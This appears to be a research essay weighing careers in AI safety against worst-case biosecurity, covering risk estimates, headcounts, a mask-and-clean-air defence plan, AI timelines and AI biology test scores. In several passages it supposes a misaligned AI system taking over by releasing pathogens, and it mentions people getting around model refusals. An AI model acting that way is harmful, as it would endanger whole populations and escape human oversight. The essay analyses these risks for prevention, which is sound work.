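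Cotra added that "bio is definitely not my lane". She had taken the size of the biological risk largely from her colleague Andrew Snyder-Beattie, so their agreement on 1–3% amounts to a single estimate. She also used the post to recruit for Snyder-Beattie's team, which was taking applications until 20 October, according to Rob Wiblin's summary of a podcast interview with Snyder-Beattie. But she was advising people to leave the field she knew best, which is some evidence that she meant it.

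### How crowded AI safety has to be

If the two fields are equally tractable and returns are logarithmic, an additional person does equal good in either field when the ratio of people equals the ratio of risks. In Cotra's ranges, the risk from AI is between about 7 times the biological risk (20% against 3%) and 30 times (30% against 1%). If 100 people work on worst-case biosecurity, the upper limit of Snyder-Beattie's count, AI safety would need between about 700 and 3,000 people before the next person would do more good in biosecurity.

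Estimates of how many people work on AI safety fall across that range. EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources*, an online reference page, gives about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in governance and policy. That count covers organisations that openly call their work AI safety. The page also mentions 80,000 Hours' looser estimate of several thousand people working on the major AI risks. The table uses 3,000 for the looser estimate and assumes 100 people work in worst-case biosecurity.

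| Risk from AI and from biology | AI safety workforce at break-even | Next person if AI safety has 1,100 people | Next person if AI safety has 3,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 3% | 667 | Biosecurity, by 1.6 times | Biosecurity, by 4.5 times |
| 25% and 2% | 1,250 | AI safety, by 1.1 times | Biosecurity, by 2.4 times |
| 30% and 1% | 3,000 | AI safety, by 2.7 times | Equal |

In the middle row, the two fields are almost level on the narrower count. EA Crux Project puts AI safety's growth at about 25% a year. At that rate, the field would have nearly 1,400 people by late 2026, and the middle row would favour biosecurity, provided that biosecurity had not grown as well.

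Correcting for how the risks interact raises the break-even workforce in the middle row from 1,250 to about 1,630, which counts against Cotra's advice.

The two headcounts also use different criteria. Snyder-Beattie counts only people working on the worst cases, which excludes nearly everyone in ordinary biosecurity. The figure of 1,100 for AI safety includes staff who work mostly on lesser harms. If only half of the 1,100 work on existential risk, the field has 550 people by Snyder-Beattie's standard, and the next person should go to AI safety in every row. But the 1,100 also omits university researchers and company staff who do relevant work under another name. Crowding alone therefore can't settle which field should get the next person, and Cotra's case also requires biosecurity to be more tractable.

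### Grants to the two fields

The comparison changes if effort is measured in money. In 2024 Open Philanthropy put about 18.4% of its grant money into risks from advanced AI and 4% into biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, an AI-to-biosecurity ratio of 4.6. It put another 15.7% into building the community that works on global catastrophes. Counting half of that as AI money raises the ratio to about 6.6. Both ratios are below the lowest of Cotra's risk ratios, so at equal tractability a donor would give the next dollar to AI safety.

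Including other funders changes this picture only a little. EA Crux Project's *Field Building Analysis* puts all philanthropic spending on AI safety in 2024 at $110–130 million. By 2025, Snyder-Beattie's programme alone had given away hundreds of millions of dollars in total and was looking to give away hundreds of millions more.

Cotra was advising workers, though, and the same numbers support that advice. Dividing Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants by the two headcounts gives biosecurity about 2.4 times as much money per person as AI safety. This ratio is rough because much of the biosecurity money supports people whom Snyder-Beattie doesn't count. But if a funder has money ready and nobody to run the projects, the logarithmic formula understates the value of another capable person and overstates the value of another dollar.

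Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that when he urges candidates to take a job, they often ask who would get it if they declined, and often he has nobody else in mind. Several parts of his plan had no one working on them full-time. This is hard to reconcile with the rumour of 50 qualified applicants for every technical post, unless most of those applicants want a defined job and his vacancies are for people who can start a project from scratch.

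AI safety organisations also have trouble finding experienced managers and operations staff. Generalists who can build an organisation are scarce in both fields, so moving one to biosecurity hurts AI safety. It does much less harm if the person's AI job would attract other good candidates.

### Why Snyder-Beattie chose biology

Snyder-Beattie himself chose biosecurity after looking at where his colleagues worked. At his institute in Oxford, which studied existential risk, almost everyone around him was working on AI. Biosecurity already had a large professional community, but very few of its members thought about the worst outcomes. He said in the interview that most of the subfields he cares about have three or four people each.

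He thinks effective altruists tend to crowd into whatever looks most important, and has compared them to five-year-olds chasing a football. He thinks many of them choose AI because it is important and forget to ask whether they can make progress on it. He also finds it hard to tell whether some AI work does more good than harm, whereas in biosecurity one can measure whether a filter or a mask stops something spreading.

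The host, Rob Wiblin, asked Snyder-Beattie whether he might be biased towards wanting people in his own field, biosecurity, and he answered "Possibly." Snyder-Beattie also admitted that he didn't have much visibility into AI work, and he thought it had become more tractable over the past ten years. Cotra knows AI but defers to others on biology, so neither of them compared the two fields from close knowledge of both.

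Kelsey Piper had already made a version of the tractability claim for a general audience in Vox in 2023. Snyder-Beattie went further by describing what people could buy, build and test.

### A plan to buy time

Snyder-Beattie's plan for when prevention fails has four parts: protective equipment, cleaner indoor air, early detection, and medical countermeasures such as drugs and vaccines. He calls it a hypothesis in *The Four Pillars* (2025), the written version of the plan. He would still rather prevent an attack, and most of his programme's budget goes to prevention, including work to stop companies selling dangerous DNA to the wrong customers.

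He prefers simple physical defences because an attacker can choose among countless pathogens, and designing one may cost far less than producing a medicine against it. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States spent more than $1 billion on smallpox vaccine for its population. Scientists later made horsepox, a related virus, for about $100,000. But a good filter stops any bacterium or virus. A wall or a mask works even against pathogens that nobody has thought of yet, and people can make masks in very large numbers in advance.

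The main piece of protective equipment is the elastomeric respirator, a reusable rubbery mask with replaceable filters. The model Snyder-Beattie showed on the podcast stops about 99% of particles in either direction. If two people each wear one, the particles passing from one to the other fall by a factor of 10,000, which he believes is enough to stop even measles. The mask fits about 90% of faces without training. Its filters last six months, and tests so far suggest the mask will keep for 20 years in storage.

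According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators*, the United States has about 50 million essential workers. Its national stockpile held about 540 million disposable N95 masks in 2022, enough to last those workers a little over ten days at one mask a day. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, in *Reusable Respirators to Protect Workers at Risk During Emergencies* (2025), also wants reusable masks in the stockpile. Stockpiling reusable masks therefore has support from people who were not comparing it with AI safety.

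The price is less certain. Wiblin had paid about $50 for his mask. Snyder-Beattie is reasonably confident of getting it down to $10 with cheaper silicone and a simpler design, and hopes for $5. At $10, masks for all 50 million essential workers would cost $500 million. He gave the example of a group of philanthropists buying 30 million masks for $300 million, which would leave two-fifths of those workers without one. He also said that masks for every American would cost a hundredth of what the country spends on missile defence, which he put at $10 billion a year. Buying $10 masks for 340 million people would cost about $170 million a year over a 20-year shelf life, before storage and delivery. That is closer to a sixtieth of missile defence spending, though still a small share.

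Whether people can tolerate wearing the masks for months matters more. They muffle speech and collect moisture, healthcare workers dislike them, and a beard can break the seal. Snyder-Beattie had not yet worn one for a full working week. The National Academies' *Personal Protective Equipment for Influenza A(H5N1) in High-Risk Farm Settings* (2026), the proceedings of a bird flu workshop, describes heat as a substantial barrier to wearing tight-fitting masks in milking parlours. One speaker recommended respirators with a powered fan as more comfortable. Workers were also unlikely to wear equipment if nobody had explained why they needed it. People facing a disease that kills nearly everyone it infects would put up with far more than dairy workers do, but they would still sweat and would have to wear the masks correctly the whole time.

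People have to take masks off to eat and sleep. To protect them then, Snyder-Beattie's cheapest suggestion is to fill rooms with a thin vapour of propylene glycol or triethylene glycol, the kind of chemicals used in theatre fog machines. The vapour can kill airborne pathogens even when it is too thin to see. The US already makes enough triethylene glycol, which is used to process natural gas, to cover all the country's industrial floor space and many homes around the clock. A household could spread it with a humidifier or by hanging up a wet towel.

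The evidence comes from experiments in military barracks in the 1940s, where the vapour cut airborne pathogens by a factor of up to about 10,000. Snyder-Beattie expects a factor of only about 30 in an ordinary building, because fresh air keeps replacing the treated air. He believes the vapour is very safe to breathe but wants more research on long exposure.

That might not be enough against something like mirror bacteria, which could also be in the air outdoors. Households would then have to blow filtered air into their homes, so that air leaks out through the cracks rather than in. Around 60% of American houses have a furnace fan strong enough to push air through a high-grade filter, and people might be able to make extra filters from the fibreglass in their walls. Laboratories already keep mice without immune systems alive in clean rooms built on the same principle, but they have trained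 staff and purpose-built rooms. Snyder-Beattie says the household version works "on paper" and that nobody was working on it full-time. His two-year goal was a small team that would test these methods and write a guidebook.

For early detection, Snyder-Beattie's programme funds the Nucleic Acid Observatory, a group of about ten people who use metagenomic sequencing on wastewater from more than 20 American sewage systems and have tried swabbing passengers on the Boston subway. Their method has already shown that influenza C was about as common as influenza A in a Missouri city. Ordinary testing had missed this, and few laboratories look for influenza C.

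Snyder-Beattie expected that by the end of 2025 the group would be able to spot a new pathogen before it had infected 1% of a population. In the United States that would be more than three million people, and he called it "not very good". Catching it at 0.1% would take roughly ten times as much sequencing. He doesn't expect this method to contain an ordinary outbreak, which hospitals would probably notice first. It is meant for a disease that spreads for months or years before anyone falls ill, in which case even a warning at 1% could save most people.

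Masks and clean air only give people time to develop a vaccine or drug, and nobody knows how long that would take. Governments and drug companies have talked of producing a new vaccine within 100 days, but Snyder-Beattie points out that the omicron variant of COVID-19 infected about 80% of China's population in six weeks. Some pathogens are also hard to treat or vaccinate against. Soviet scientists bred plague that survived 16 antibiotics, and researchers have looked for an HIV vaccine for 40 years without finding one.

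He is optimistic about the long run because of what he calls the wrench hypothesis. Anything that copies itself has to take in nutrients and run delicate molecular machinery, so there should always be some molecule that jams that machinery, as antibiotics do in bacteria. With good enough software, scientists might design several such molecules as soon as they had a pathogen's genetic sequence. He calls this science fiction for now and doesn't expect it within the two and a half years he has set for the rest of the plan. One researcher on his team was looking into it.

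### Whether the plan could halve the risk

The claim that the plan could cut the risk "by at least half" comes from Wiblin's introduction to the interview. Neither he nor Snyder-Beattie gave a calculation. Snyder-Beattie himself said only that the plan could cut the risk substantially.

The difference matters because Cotra's argument depends mostly on the estimate. Suppose the plan takes a workforce of 400 rather than 100, and that it does halve the risk. Going from 100 to 400 is two doublings, so each removes a quarter of the original risk. Estimates for AI safety range from about 3% to 10% per doubling, so biosecurity would be between 2.5 and 8 times as tractable.

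With a multiplier of 2.5 for biosecurity, and risks of 25% from AI and 2% from pandemics, the next person should go to biosecurity once AI safety has 500 people, and it already has at least twice that. Moving about 100 of the 1,100 people in AI safety would bring the two fields into balance. That would double the worst-case estimate of the biosecurity workforce and leave more than nine-tenths of the AI safety workforce in place. Cotra's phrase "a number of generalist EAs" fits a shift of that size well.

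If the plan removes a tenth of the risk instead of half, each doubling removes 5%. Biosecurity is then about as tractable as AI safety, and the answer again depends on how crowded each field is. Nobody has explained the estimate of half, and a fivefold error in it would undo the case.

The estimate of half may be optimistic. The plan assumes that someone stops the attacker after the first release. A government at war might manage that, but an AI system running on hidden servers could keep producing new pathogens. Snyder-Beattie also said that the plan would be less likely to work if the disease were released after a nuclear war, as the Soviet Union intended with its biological weapons, or alongside cyberattacks and drones. In a mirror-bacteria disaster, crops might fail at the same time. These combinations probably account for a large part of the remaining existential risk, because a single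 disease in an otherwise working world is the case people are most likely to survive anyway.

But the parts do not all have to succeed. Snyder-Beattie thinks good masks alone might be enough for a while against a virus that passes only between people. Sealed houses are for the rarer threats that persist in the environment. Even partial success could keep power stations and water plants running, which would make a collapse of civilisation less likely.

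Masks are therefore the strongest part of the case for tractability. Factories can already make them, their filtering is easy to measure, and several groups outside Snyder-Beattie's team recommend stockpiling them. Sealed houses and rapid drug design are research projects with uncertain results. An engineer is much more likely to finish something useful on the mask project than on the drug project, though the drug project might matter more if it worked.

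One person had already made the move Cotra recommended. She trained as a mechanical engineer and briefly ran METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, before joining the mask project. At the time of the interview, the project had about three full-time staff and needed a permanent chief executive and people who understood manufacturing and logistics.

### What the risk figures leave out

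Eli Lifland, a forecaster who works on AI, questioned Cotra's numbers the day after she posted them. He asked whether her 1–3% figure included biological disasters that AI helps to cause, and whether it allowed for superintelligent AI arriving soon.

Cotra thought Snyder-Beattie's estimate included people using AI to design worse pathogens, whether they released them on purpose or by accident, but excluded a misaligned AI system using a bioweapon to take over. She added that he expects superintelligence about as soon as she does, and that his estimate allows for this.

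Cotra noted that the exclusion makes biosecurity look less important than it is, because masks and clean air would also help against an AI system's bioweapons. She expected the effect to be modest, since bioweapons are only one path to an AI takeover, but it could be larger. If a tenth of a 25% risk from AI comes from pathogens that these defences could stop, biosecurity addresses 4.5 percentage points of risk instead of 2, and the ratio of AI risk to biological risk falls from 12.5 to less than 6. However, an AI system trying to seize power could attack in several ways at once, and the plan is weakest against that kind of attack.

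Lifland also objected that comparing chances of catastrophe ignores everything else that depends on AI. People who work on AI can also try to make the future better if humanity survives, prevent vast suffering, or stop a small group from using AI to seize power. He mentioned a general rule of working on whatever will most shape the future, especially if it may arrive soon.

Cotra accepted that anyone who cares about these goals and is a good fit for them has a much stronger reason to stay in AI. But she said that most generalists in the field work on preventing AI takeover or more ordinary misuse, and that the comparison with biosecurity is fair for them.

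That answer is right about the value of their present jobs, but opportunity cost depends on the best alternative job. A policy researcher who now works on ordinary misuse might do more good by switching to preventing AI-assisted coups than by switching to biosecurity. Cotra's advice still holds for people who lack the skills to work on preventing coups, probably including many of the engineers she had in mind. It is weaker for someone who writes well and understands government, because those skills are valuable in both fields.

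David Thorstad also raised doubts about existential risk from biology, and Snyder-Beattie replied by pointing to mirror bacteria. If Thorstad is right, the 1–3% figure is far too high. At 0.1%, AI safety would need 25,000 people to break even at equal tractability, which is more than any of these headcounts.

Earlier in 2025, 80,000 Hours had made roughly the opposite choice. After years of giving career advice on many problems, it announced that it would focus on helping the world safely handle the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). Its staff thought such AI might be only a few years away. Snyder-Beattie nevertheless gave the first public account of his plan on its podcast.

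Cotra was writing to people already in AI safety, while 80,000 Hours mostly advises people who have yet to choose a field. If anything, this sharpens the disagreement, because someone with three years in AI policy loses contacts and experience by leaving, while a new graduate loses almost nothing by starting in biosecurity. If Cotra is right about where the next generalist should go, a career adviser has even more reason to send newcomers to biosecurity. Each newcomer who joins AI safety instead also makes that field a little more crowded, which strengthens her case for sending the next newcomer to biosecurity.

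### From a plan to a programme

Snyder-Beattie gave the interview in August 2025, so his deadline of two and a half years falls in early 2028. He chose that deadline partly because he thought the work could be done by then and partly because AI might soon make biological weapons easier to build. At the time of the interview, the American defence department had ordered some of the reusable masks, but he knew of no other large buyer.

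Most of the activity since then has been recruitment and fundraising. The written plan appeared by late October 2025. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on these risks, uses Snyder-Beattie's essay as a core reading. Founders Pledge, which advises donors and makes grants, has backed two projects that lobby for better protective equipment. It argues that ordinary N95 masks may not protect vital workers well enough in a very contagious pandemic.

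Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, invited proposals for preventing engineered biological threats and for responding better if prevention fails. Applicants had until 11 May 2026 to submit an initial outline of up to 500 words. A funder that makes an open call usually has more money than good ideas or people to carry them out. This supports Cotra's view that workers are scarcer than money in biosecurity, but it is only indirect evidence that the work is tractable. More direct evidence would be a factory producing masks at $10 each, or a family living safely for a month in a house sealed according to the guidebook.

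## Whether the arrival of advanced AI makes pandemic work pointless

Snyder-Beattie's plan will take years, and some people who might join it expect superintelligent AI within a few years. They may conclude that pandemic work is pointless, no matter how few people do it. The view that AI's arrival will make work on other problems worthless goes further than Campos's view in 2022 that AI was by far the larger problem.

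Researchers at Rethink Priorities examined this claim in a 2025 essay and distinguished three versions: aligned AI may solve the other problems, misaligned AI may make them irrelevant, or AI may change the world so much that it is better to save resources and wait. They rejected all three as general rules but accepted that AI might undermine particular projects. Most of their examples concern farming and global health, and their answers do not all apply equally well to pandemics.

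One reader fairly objected that most people who put AI first do so because they think it matters more, not because they think other work has become useless. Refuting the three versions of the argument can't show that anyone should work on pandemics, only that people still have to compare the two fields on risk, crowding and tractability.

### Leaving pandemics to aligned AI

In *AI can solve all EA problems, so why keep focusing on them?*, Albert (2025) argued that anyone who expects superintelligence should expect it to be able to deal with pandemics, poverty and animal welfare. Albert wanted more money to go to AI alignment instead, especially to automating alignment research, because human researchers seemed unlikely to finish it soon.

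A reader replied that even if AI ends all disease in five years, many children will die of malaria before then. Rethink Priorities made the same point about other causes, but the argument is weaker for the worst pandemics. A malaria charity saves lives every year, while a mask stockpile built for a catastrophe will probably sit unused for any given five years. The stockpile's value depends on how likely the catastrophe is in that time.

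Rethink Priorities also asked how AI would solve these problems. Once a solution is found, people still have to make it reliable, pay for it, get legal approval and persuade others to use it. Scientists have developed highly effective treatments for HIV, but American politicians cut the funding and infrastructure that delivered them. The essay cites an estimate that political failures like this will cause 14 million deaths between 2025 and 2030.

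The answer therefore differs between the parts of Snyder-Beattie's plan. AI would affect drug design most. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues against leaving most problems to superintelligence but makes an exception for drug discovery. If AI is about to speed it up greatly, today's manual searches matter only until that happens. An AI system might also design a better mask quickly, but somebody would still have to build the factory, fill the warehouses and get a government to pay. A country that starts after the outbreak has to do all this while its workers are falling ill.

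Rethink Priorities also remarked that there is no "Big Malaria" that will use AI to make the disease more drug-resistant. Engineered pandemics, however, are planned by people, who may have AI too. In reply to a reader, the team gave the example of making ingredients for biological weapons harder to buy. This might be a good investment while attackers lack the knowledge to make the weapons, but it becomes a much better one if AI supplies that knowledge.

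Timing also matters. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends early work on dangers that arrive before superintelligence can help with them, such as highly destructive technologies. It also recommends starting early on anything with a long lead time, such as a treaty, and on gathering data that would let AI help sooner. Pandemic defence includes all three kinds of work. According to *AIxBio looks pretty bad*, efforts to delay the spread of dangerous capabilities have mostly failed and detection efforts have done fairly well, so the urgent work is on defence, including making sure that food and other essentials still reach people during a worst-case pandemic.

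### If misaligned AI kills everyone anyway

The second version is easy to answer if either survival or doom is nearly certain, but most people who make the argument put the odds somewhere in between. At a 25% risk of AI catastrophe, preventing a pandemic keeps three-quarters of its long-term value. Rethink Priorities compared this with nuclear war. A big enough nuclear war would also make most other work irrelevant, yet hardly anyone thinks all other work should stop until the danger has passed.

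The argument does work at very high probabilities, but it can also lead away from AI. *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* points out that a donor who is at least 99% sure that AI will kill everyone could fund alignment or a worldwide halt to AI development, or could give up on the long-term future and help people now. For a donor who chooses to help people now, ordinary pandemics are relevant again. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that the Center for Global Development, a research organisation, gives even odds of a pandemic at least as bad as COVID-19 within 25 years. If the yearly risk is constant, the chance is about 8% over three years and 24% over ten. Preventing such a pandemic would do a lot of good even if everyone had only a few years left, though a malaria charity might do more.

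Cotra pointed out that pandemic work also helps against an AI system that uses pathogens to take over. Snyder-Beattie suggested that good defences might even deter such a system, since threatening people with a disease they can survive would achieve little.

### Waiting until the world settles down

The third version is that nobody knows what the world will look like after AI, so donors should invest their money and workers should build skills until more is known. Rethink Priorities answered that waiting nearly always brings better information, and that this has never been a good enough reason to put off everything. Some facts will also stay the same after AI arrives. A field that stops work loses its experts, so it may have nobody left who can use the new information.

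The case for acting now is unusually strong for masks. People will still be exposed to airborne pathogens after AI arrives, and masks bought now should still work then, so a donor who buys them early doesn't need to predict much about AI. Waiting makes more sense for the drug project, because better software may soon do the same work at a fraction of the cost. Hardly anyone discussed mirror bacteria ten years ago, so it also makes sense to hold back some money for threats that nobody has thought of yet.

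### How much of the risk comes before AI

All three versions depend on timing, and an example with invented numbers shows how much. Suppose the chance of an existential biological catastrophe is 0.04% a year, or about 2% over 50 years, and a defence project takes five years to deliver and then cuts the yearly risk by a tenth. Suppose also, as the worst case for pandemic work, that advanced AI either ends biological risk completely or kills everyone on the day it arrives, so the project does no good afterwards.

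| Advanced AI arrives after | Share of the 50-year risk that comes before AI | Useful years of a project that takes five years | Value compared with no AI | Useful years of a project that takes one year | Value compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 6% | 0 | 0% | 2 | 4% |
| 10 years | 20% | 5 | 11% | 9 | 18% |
| 30 years | 60% | 25 | 56% | 29 | 59% |
| More than 50 years | 100% | 45 | 100% | 49 | 100% |

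Without AI, the five-year project removes 0.18 percentage points of risk over the 50 years. If AI arrives after ten years, the project removes only 0.02 points. Delivering it in one year instead of five nearly doubles its value in the ten-year case but adds only about a sixth in the 30-year case. People who expect AI soon should therefore care a great deal about how quickly a project delivers and be wary of waiting. If a donor who expects AI in ten years waits two years before starting the five-year project, the project will have three useful years instead of five.

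Uncertainty about when advanced AI will arrive strengthens the case for the project. Someone who gives each of the first three dates a one-third chance should expect ten useful years, or 22% of the full value. Five-sixths of that comes from the chance that AI takes 30 years to arrive. A project can be worth doing even if it looks useless on the date a person thinks most likely, because that person might be wrong.

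The third premise of the opportunity-cost argument, that the next worker does more good outside AI safety, becomes harder to defend if AI is near. Another reader of the Rethink Priorities essay suggested that AI might remove 50–90% of the value of other work without making it useless. On Cotra's middle figures (25% for AI and 2% for biology), a 50% loss in the value of pandemic work raises the break-even size of the AI safety workforce from 1,250 people to 2,500. A 90% loss raises it to 12,500, far above any of the headcounts.

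But it is easy to discount pandemic risk for AI twice. Cotra believed Snyder-Beattie's 1–3% estimate already accounted for superintelligence arriving soon. If so, the 2% already reflects a dangerous period cut short by AI, and the yearly risk before then must be higher than 0.04%. If that 2% is spread evenly over ten years, a project that takes five years comes too late to reduce half of it. The break-even number is then 2,500, and it falls back towards 1,250 for faster projects. A similar deduction for slow AI safety projects would lower it further.

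### Worse before better

The example's harshest assumption is that biological risk stays level until AI arrives and then vanishes. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) gives reasons to doubt this. It responds to the view that developers should hurry to build aligned superintelligence because the longer humanity waits, the more likely an engineered pathogen is to kill everyone first.

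The essay assumes that nobody in 2026 knows enough biology to make a pathogen that would kill everyone, but that humanity probably will within a hundred years. If AI produces a century of progress in a decade, somebody could have the knowledge by 2036. Training AI systems to refuse dangerous requests would not prevent this, because people find ways around refusals and at least one company will probably do this training badly. Even perfect refusals would leave the main problem, which is that general advances in biology bring an attacker closer to success without direct help from AI.

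On this view, the danger ends only when AI controls science so completely that no human can misuse it. A long gap between AI that speeds up biology and AI with that much control would expose people to new pathogens for longer, but a short gap would give them little chance to make sure that the AI is safe.

One reader objected that AI will speed up defence too. The reader gave the example of Mythos, an AI model that can find security flaws in software, and argued that defenders who get it slightly before attackers can fix every flaw it finds. Another reader doubted that biology is so favourable to defenders, who may have to protect crops and wild animals as well as people. Defences against a pandemic are also harder to distribute, because a software company can send a repair to millions of computers in a day, while masks have to be delivered physically.

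The essay's weakest step is to treat the balance between attack and defence as irrelevant, on the grounds that the ability to kill everyone rises from zero to something above zero either way. The risk depends on how likely an attack is to succeed, and good defences could keep that chance very low. It is also doubtful that the ability started at zero. One critic suspected that some states had for decades been able to make a pathogen capable of killing everyone, but that none wanted to do so. If that is right, AI's main effect is to help the few groups that do.

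The argument about speed is stronger, and it holds even if AI doesn't raise the total risk. The essay concedes that a century's worth of research might be no more dangerous overall if AI did it in a decade than if humans did it over a hundred years. But people would have much less time to respond. If the risk is spread evenly, a defence that takes five years to build would be ready for 95% of it when the research takes a hundred years, but only half when it takes ten.

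The table shows how a dangerous period would change the earlier example, again using invented numbers. In the middle column, biological risk stays at 0.04% a year until AI ends it, five years after arriving. In the last column, the risk is five times higher during those five years. Both columns assume that people survive the arrival of AI.

| Advanced AI arrives after | Value of the five-year project if AI ends the risk at once | If AI takes five years to end it | If the risk is also five times higher in those years |
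|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0% | 7% | 33% |
| 10 years | 11% | 22% | 67% |
| 30 years | 56% | 67% | 111% |

As before, 100% is what the project would achieve over 50 years without AI. In the 30-year case, AI makes the project slightly more valuable than it would be without AI. The belief that AI will help attackers before it helps defenders is therefore a poor reason to call pandemic work pointless. The increase could be larger or smaller than fivefold. Mirror bacteria, for example, were thought to be at least ten years away, but George Church and other leading biologists worry that AI could bring them sooner.

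Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note on how the date of advanced AI affects the value of work on it, points out that a high yearly risk before superintelligence is also a reason to keep that period as short as possible. Two contributors separately estimated the chance of a catastrophe such as war or a bioweapon over about the next century, assuming that nobody seizes extreme power and AI does not take over. One put it at 3% if AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, 4% if by 2035 and 5% if by 2045. The other gave 1.5%, 3% and 4.5% for the same dates. They described many of the note's numbers as "illegible guesses".

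On those guesses, reaching advanced AI in 2027 instead of 2035 avoids 1 to 1.5 percentage points of catastrophic risk. If rushing raises the risk of an AI takeover by much more than that, it does more harm than good. Forethought judged that takeover was probably more likely with the earlier date, because progress would be faster and institutions would have less time to react. So the case for hurrying AI to prevent pandemics is weak even for someone who accepts that delay does some harm.

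Bostrom (2026) makes another case for speed in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that moving quickly is often best for people who already exist. But he expressly leaves out the question of how to minimise existential risk, so the paper doesn't support the claim that pandemics are a reason to hurry.

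People can choose how to direct AI as well as how fast to develop it. A reader of the "worse before better" essay suggested steering it towards defence, for instance by collecting data and training systems to watch for outbreaks. This might provide more time, though the reader admitted that stronger surveillance has its own dangers and that governments would need to limit it to biology.

### Whether AI safety projects have the same problem

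Rethink Priorities argued that these considerations also weaken the case for AI safety work. If AI can be trusted to solve every problem, it should also solve AI safety. If AI is too unpredictable to plan around, researchers can't know whether current techniques will work on future systems. The team added that some AI safety work might bring dangerous AI closer, which pandemic work is much less likely to do.

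Aligned superintelligence can't solve the problem of how to align superintelligence, because it wouldn't exist until somebody had solved it. Weaker systems might help, as Albert hoped. If they can do good safety research before AI becomes dangerous, some of today's safety research will be work that AI could have done later, like today's manual search for drugs. People would still have to check the results, and they might have only a few months to do it.

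Forethought notes that recruiting school and university students into AI safety is worth much less if AI research is automated by 2027 than if that happens in 2035 or 2045. The same is true of supporting candidates for junior political office, who need years to gain influence. Building up AI safety research in China also takes a long time. A donor who rejects a mask factory for being too slow should reject these projects as well.

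The two fields differ, though, if advanced AI arrives a little later. A safety project that takes five years is useless if AI arrives after three, as is the mask project on the harshest assumptions. If AI arrives after ten years, the safety project may keep its full value, as long as it still suits the systems of the time, because it only has to be ready for that one event. The mask project reduces risk year by year, so it keeps only 11% to 67% of its value, because some of the risk passes before the masks are ready and AI ends the risk that would have come after year ten. Rethink Priorities was therefore right that short timelines can ruin projects in both fields, but a ten-year timeline favours AI safety.

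This argument doesn't favour all AI safety spending equally. Forethought advised people who already know the field and can start at once to concentrate on the shorter end of a two-to-ten-year range. It advised funders to look towards the longer end, partly because new organisations need time to grow and partly because donors may later be able to pay for large amounts of AI labour.

Someone who expects advanced AI in three years has fewer options in either field. In AI safety, Forethought favours detailed plans using existing techniques. In biosecurity, the closest equivalent is to buy masks already in production and get them to the workers who keep power, water and food supplies running. A generalist choosing on that timeline should compare those two jobs rather than what either field could achieve with another ten years.

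## AI-assisted bioweapons, where the two causes overlap

The comparisons so far have mostly treated AI and biology as separate dangers, but some disasters would involve both. A terrorist might use a chatbot to help make a pathogen, or an AI system might release one while trying to take over. Work in either AI safety or biosecurity could help prevent these disasters, and the ratio between the two risks depends heavily on which field they are counted under.

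Cotra's figures count human attacks that use AI under biology, and AI takeovers under AI. Her middle estimates are 25% for AI and 2% for biology. Suppose that AI assistance accounts for half of the 2%, and that AI systems use pathogens in a tenth of the 25%. Both fractions are invented. The overlap is then 1 percentage point of AI-assisted attacks and 2.5 points of takeovers that use pathogens. The table shows the effect of moving these points between the two fields, with 1,100 people in AI safety and 100 in worst-case biosecurity, assuming the fields are equally tractable.

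| Where the overlap counts | AI | Biology | Risk ratio | Where the next person does more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All under AI | 26% | 1% | 26 | AI safety, by 2.4 times |
| AI-assisted attacks under biology, takeovers under AI | 25% | 2% | 12.5 | AI safety, by 1.1 times |
| All under both | 26% | 4.5% | 5.8 | Biosecurity, by 1.9 times |
| All under biology | 22.5% | 4.5% | 5 | Biosecurity, by 2.2 times |

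The total risk is 27% in every row. Adding the two figures in the "under both" row gives 30.5% because 3.5 points are counted twice. That sum overstates the total risk, but counting the shared risk under both fields can be correct when choosing a job, since work in either field can reduce it.

A better method is to drop the labels and ask what each field's work does to each part of the risk. The earlier formula for the value of the next worker then becomes

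(p₁·k₁ + p₂·k₂ + …) / x

with a separate risk p and tractability k for each part, and x still the effort already in the field. An AI safety researcher gets credit for preventing AI-assisted attacks only if their work makes such attacks less likely.

The headcounts have the same problem. Suppose 50 of the 1,100 people in AI safety work on stopping AI from helping attackers. If they count as biosecurity staff instead, the fields have 1,050 and 150 people, and the staffing ratio falls from 11 to 7. With Cotra's ratio of 12.5, AI safety's lead then grows from 1.1 times to 1.8. Someone who counts AI-assisted attacks as a biological risk but counts the people working on them as AI safety staff understates how many people work on biosecurity.

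### Test scores and forecasts

The size of the overlap depends partly on uplift, which is how much an AI system raises a person's ability to do harm compared with other available tools. At the end of 2024, the review *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* described existing studies as nascent and often speculative, but much better evidence has appeared since.

The best-known measure is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 279 questions about why laboratory experiments have gone wrong. Virologists wrote the questions, most of which include images, and a test-taker must select every correct answer to get the mark. Human experts scored 22% on questions from their own specialities. Richard Moulange, then at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Wiblin in January 2026 that teams of experts had reached about 40%, and that OpenAI's o3 model had scored about 45% in early 2025.

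Newer models do better. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58% in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September. Two earlier Claude models scored 55% and 59%, and a change in how Anthropic ran the test moved their scores by three or four points, so the differences between recent models mean little. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) ranks Beam among the best models on the test, but only on the 107 questions without images.

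The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, first without conditions and then assuming each of 13 possible AI capabilities. In the resulting paper, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert's estimate is 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, found that o3 had already reached it by April 2025.

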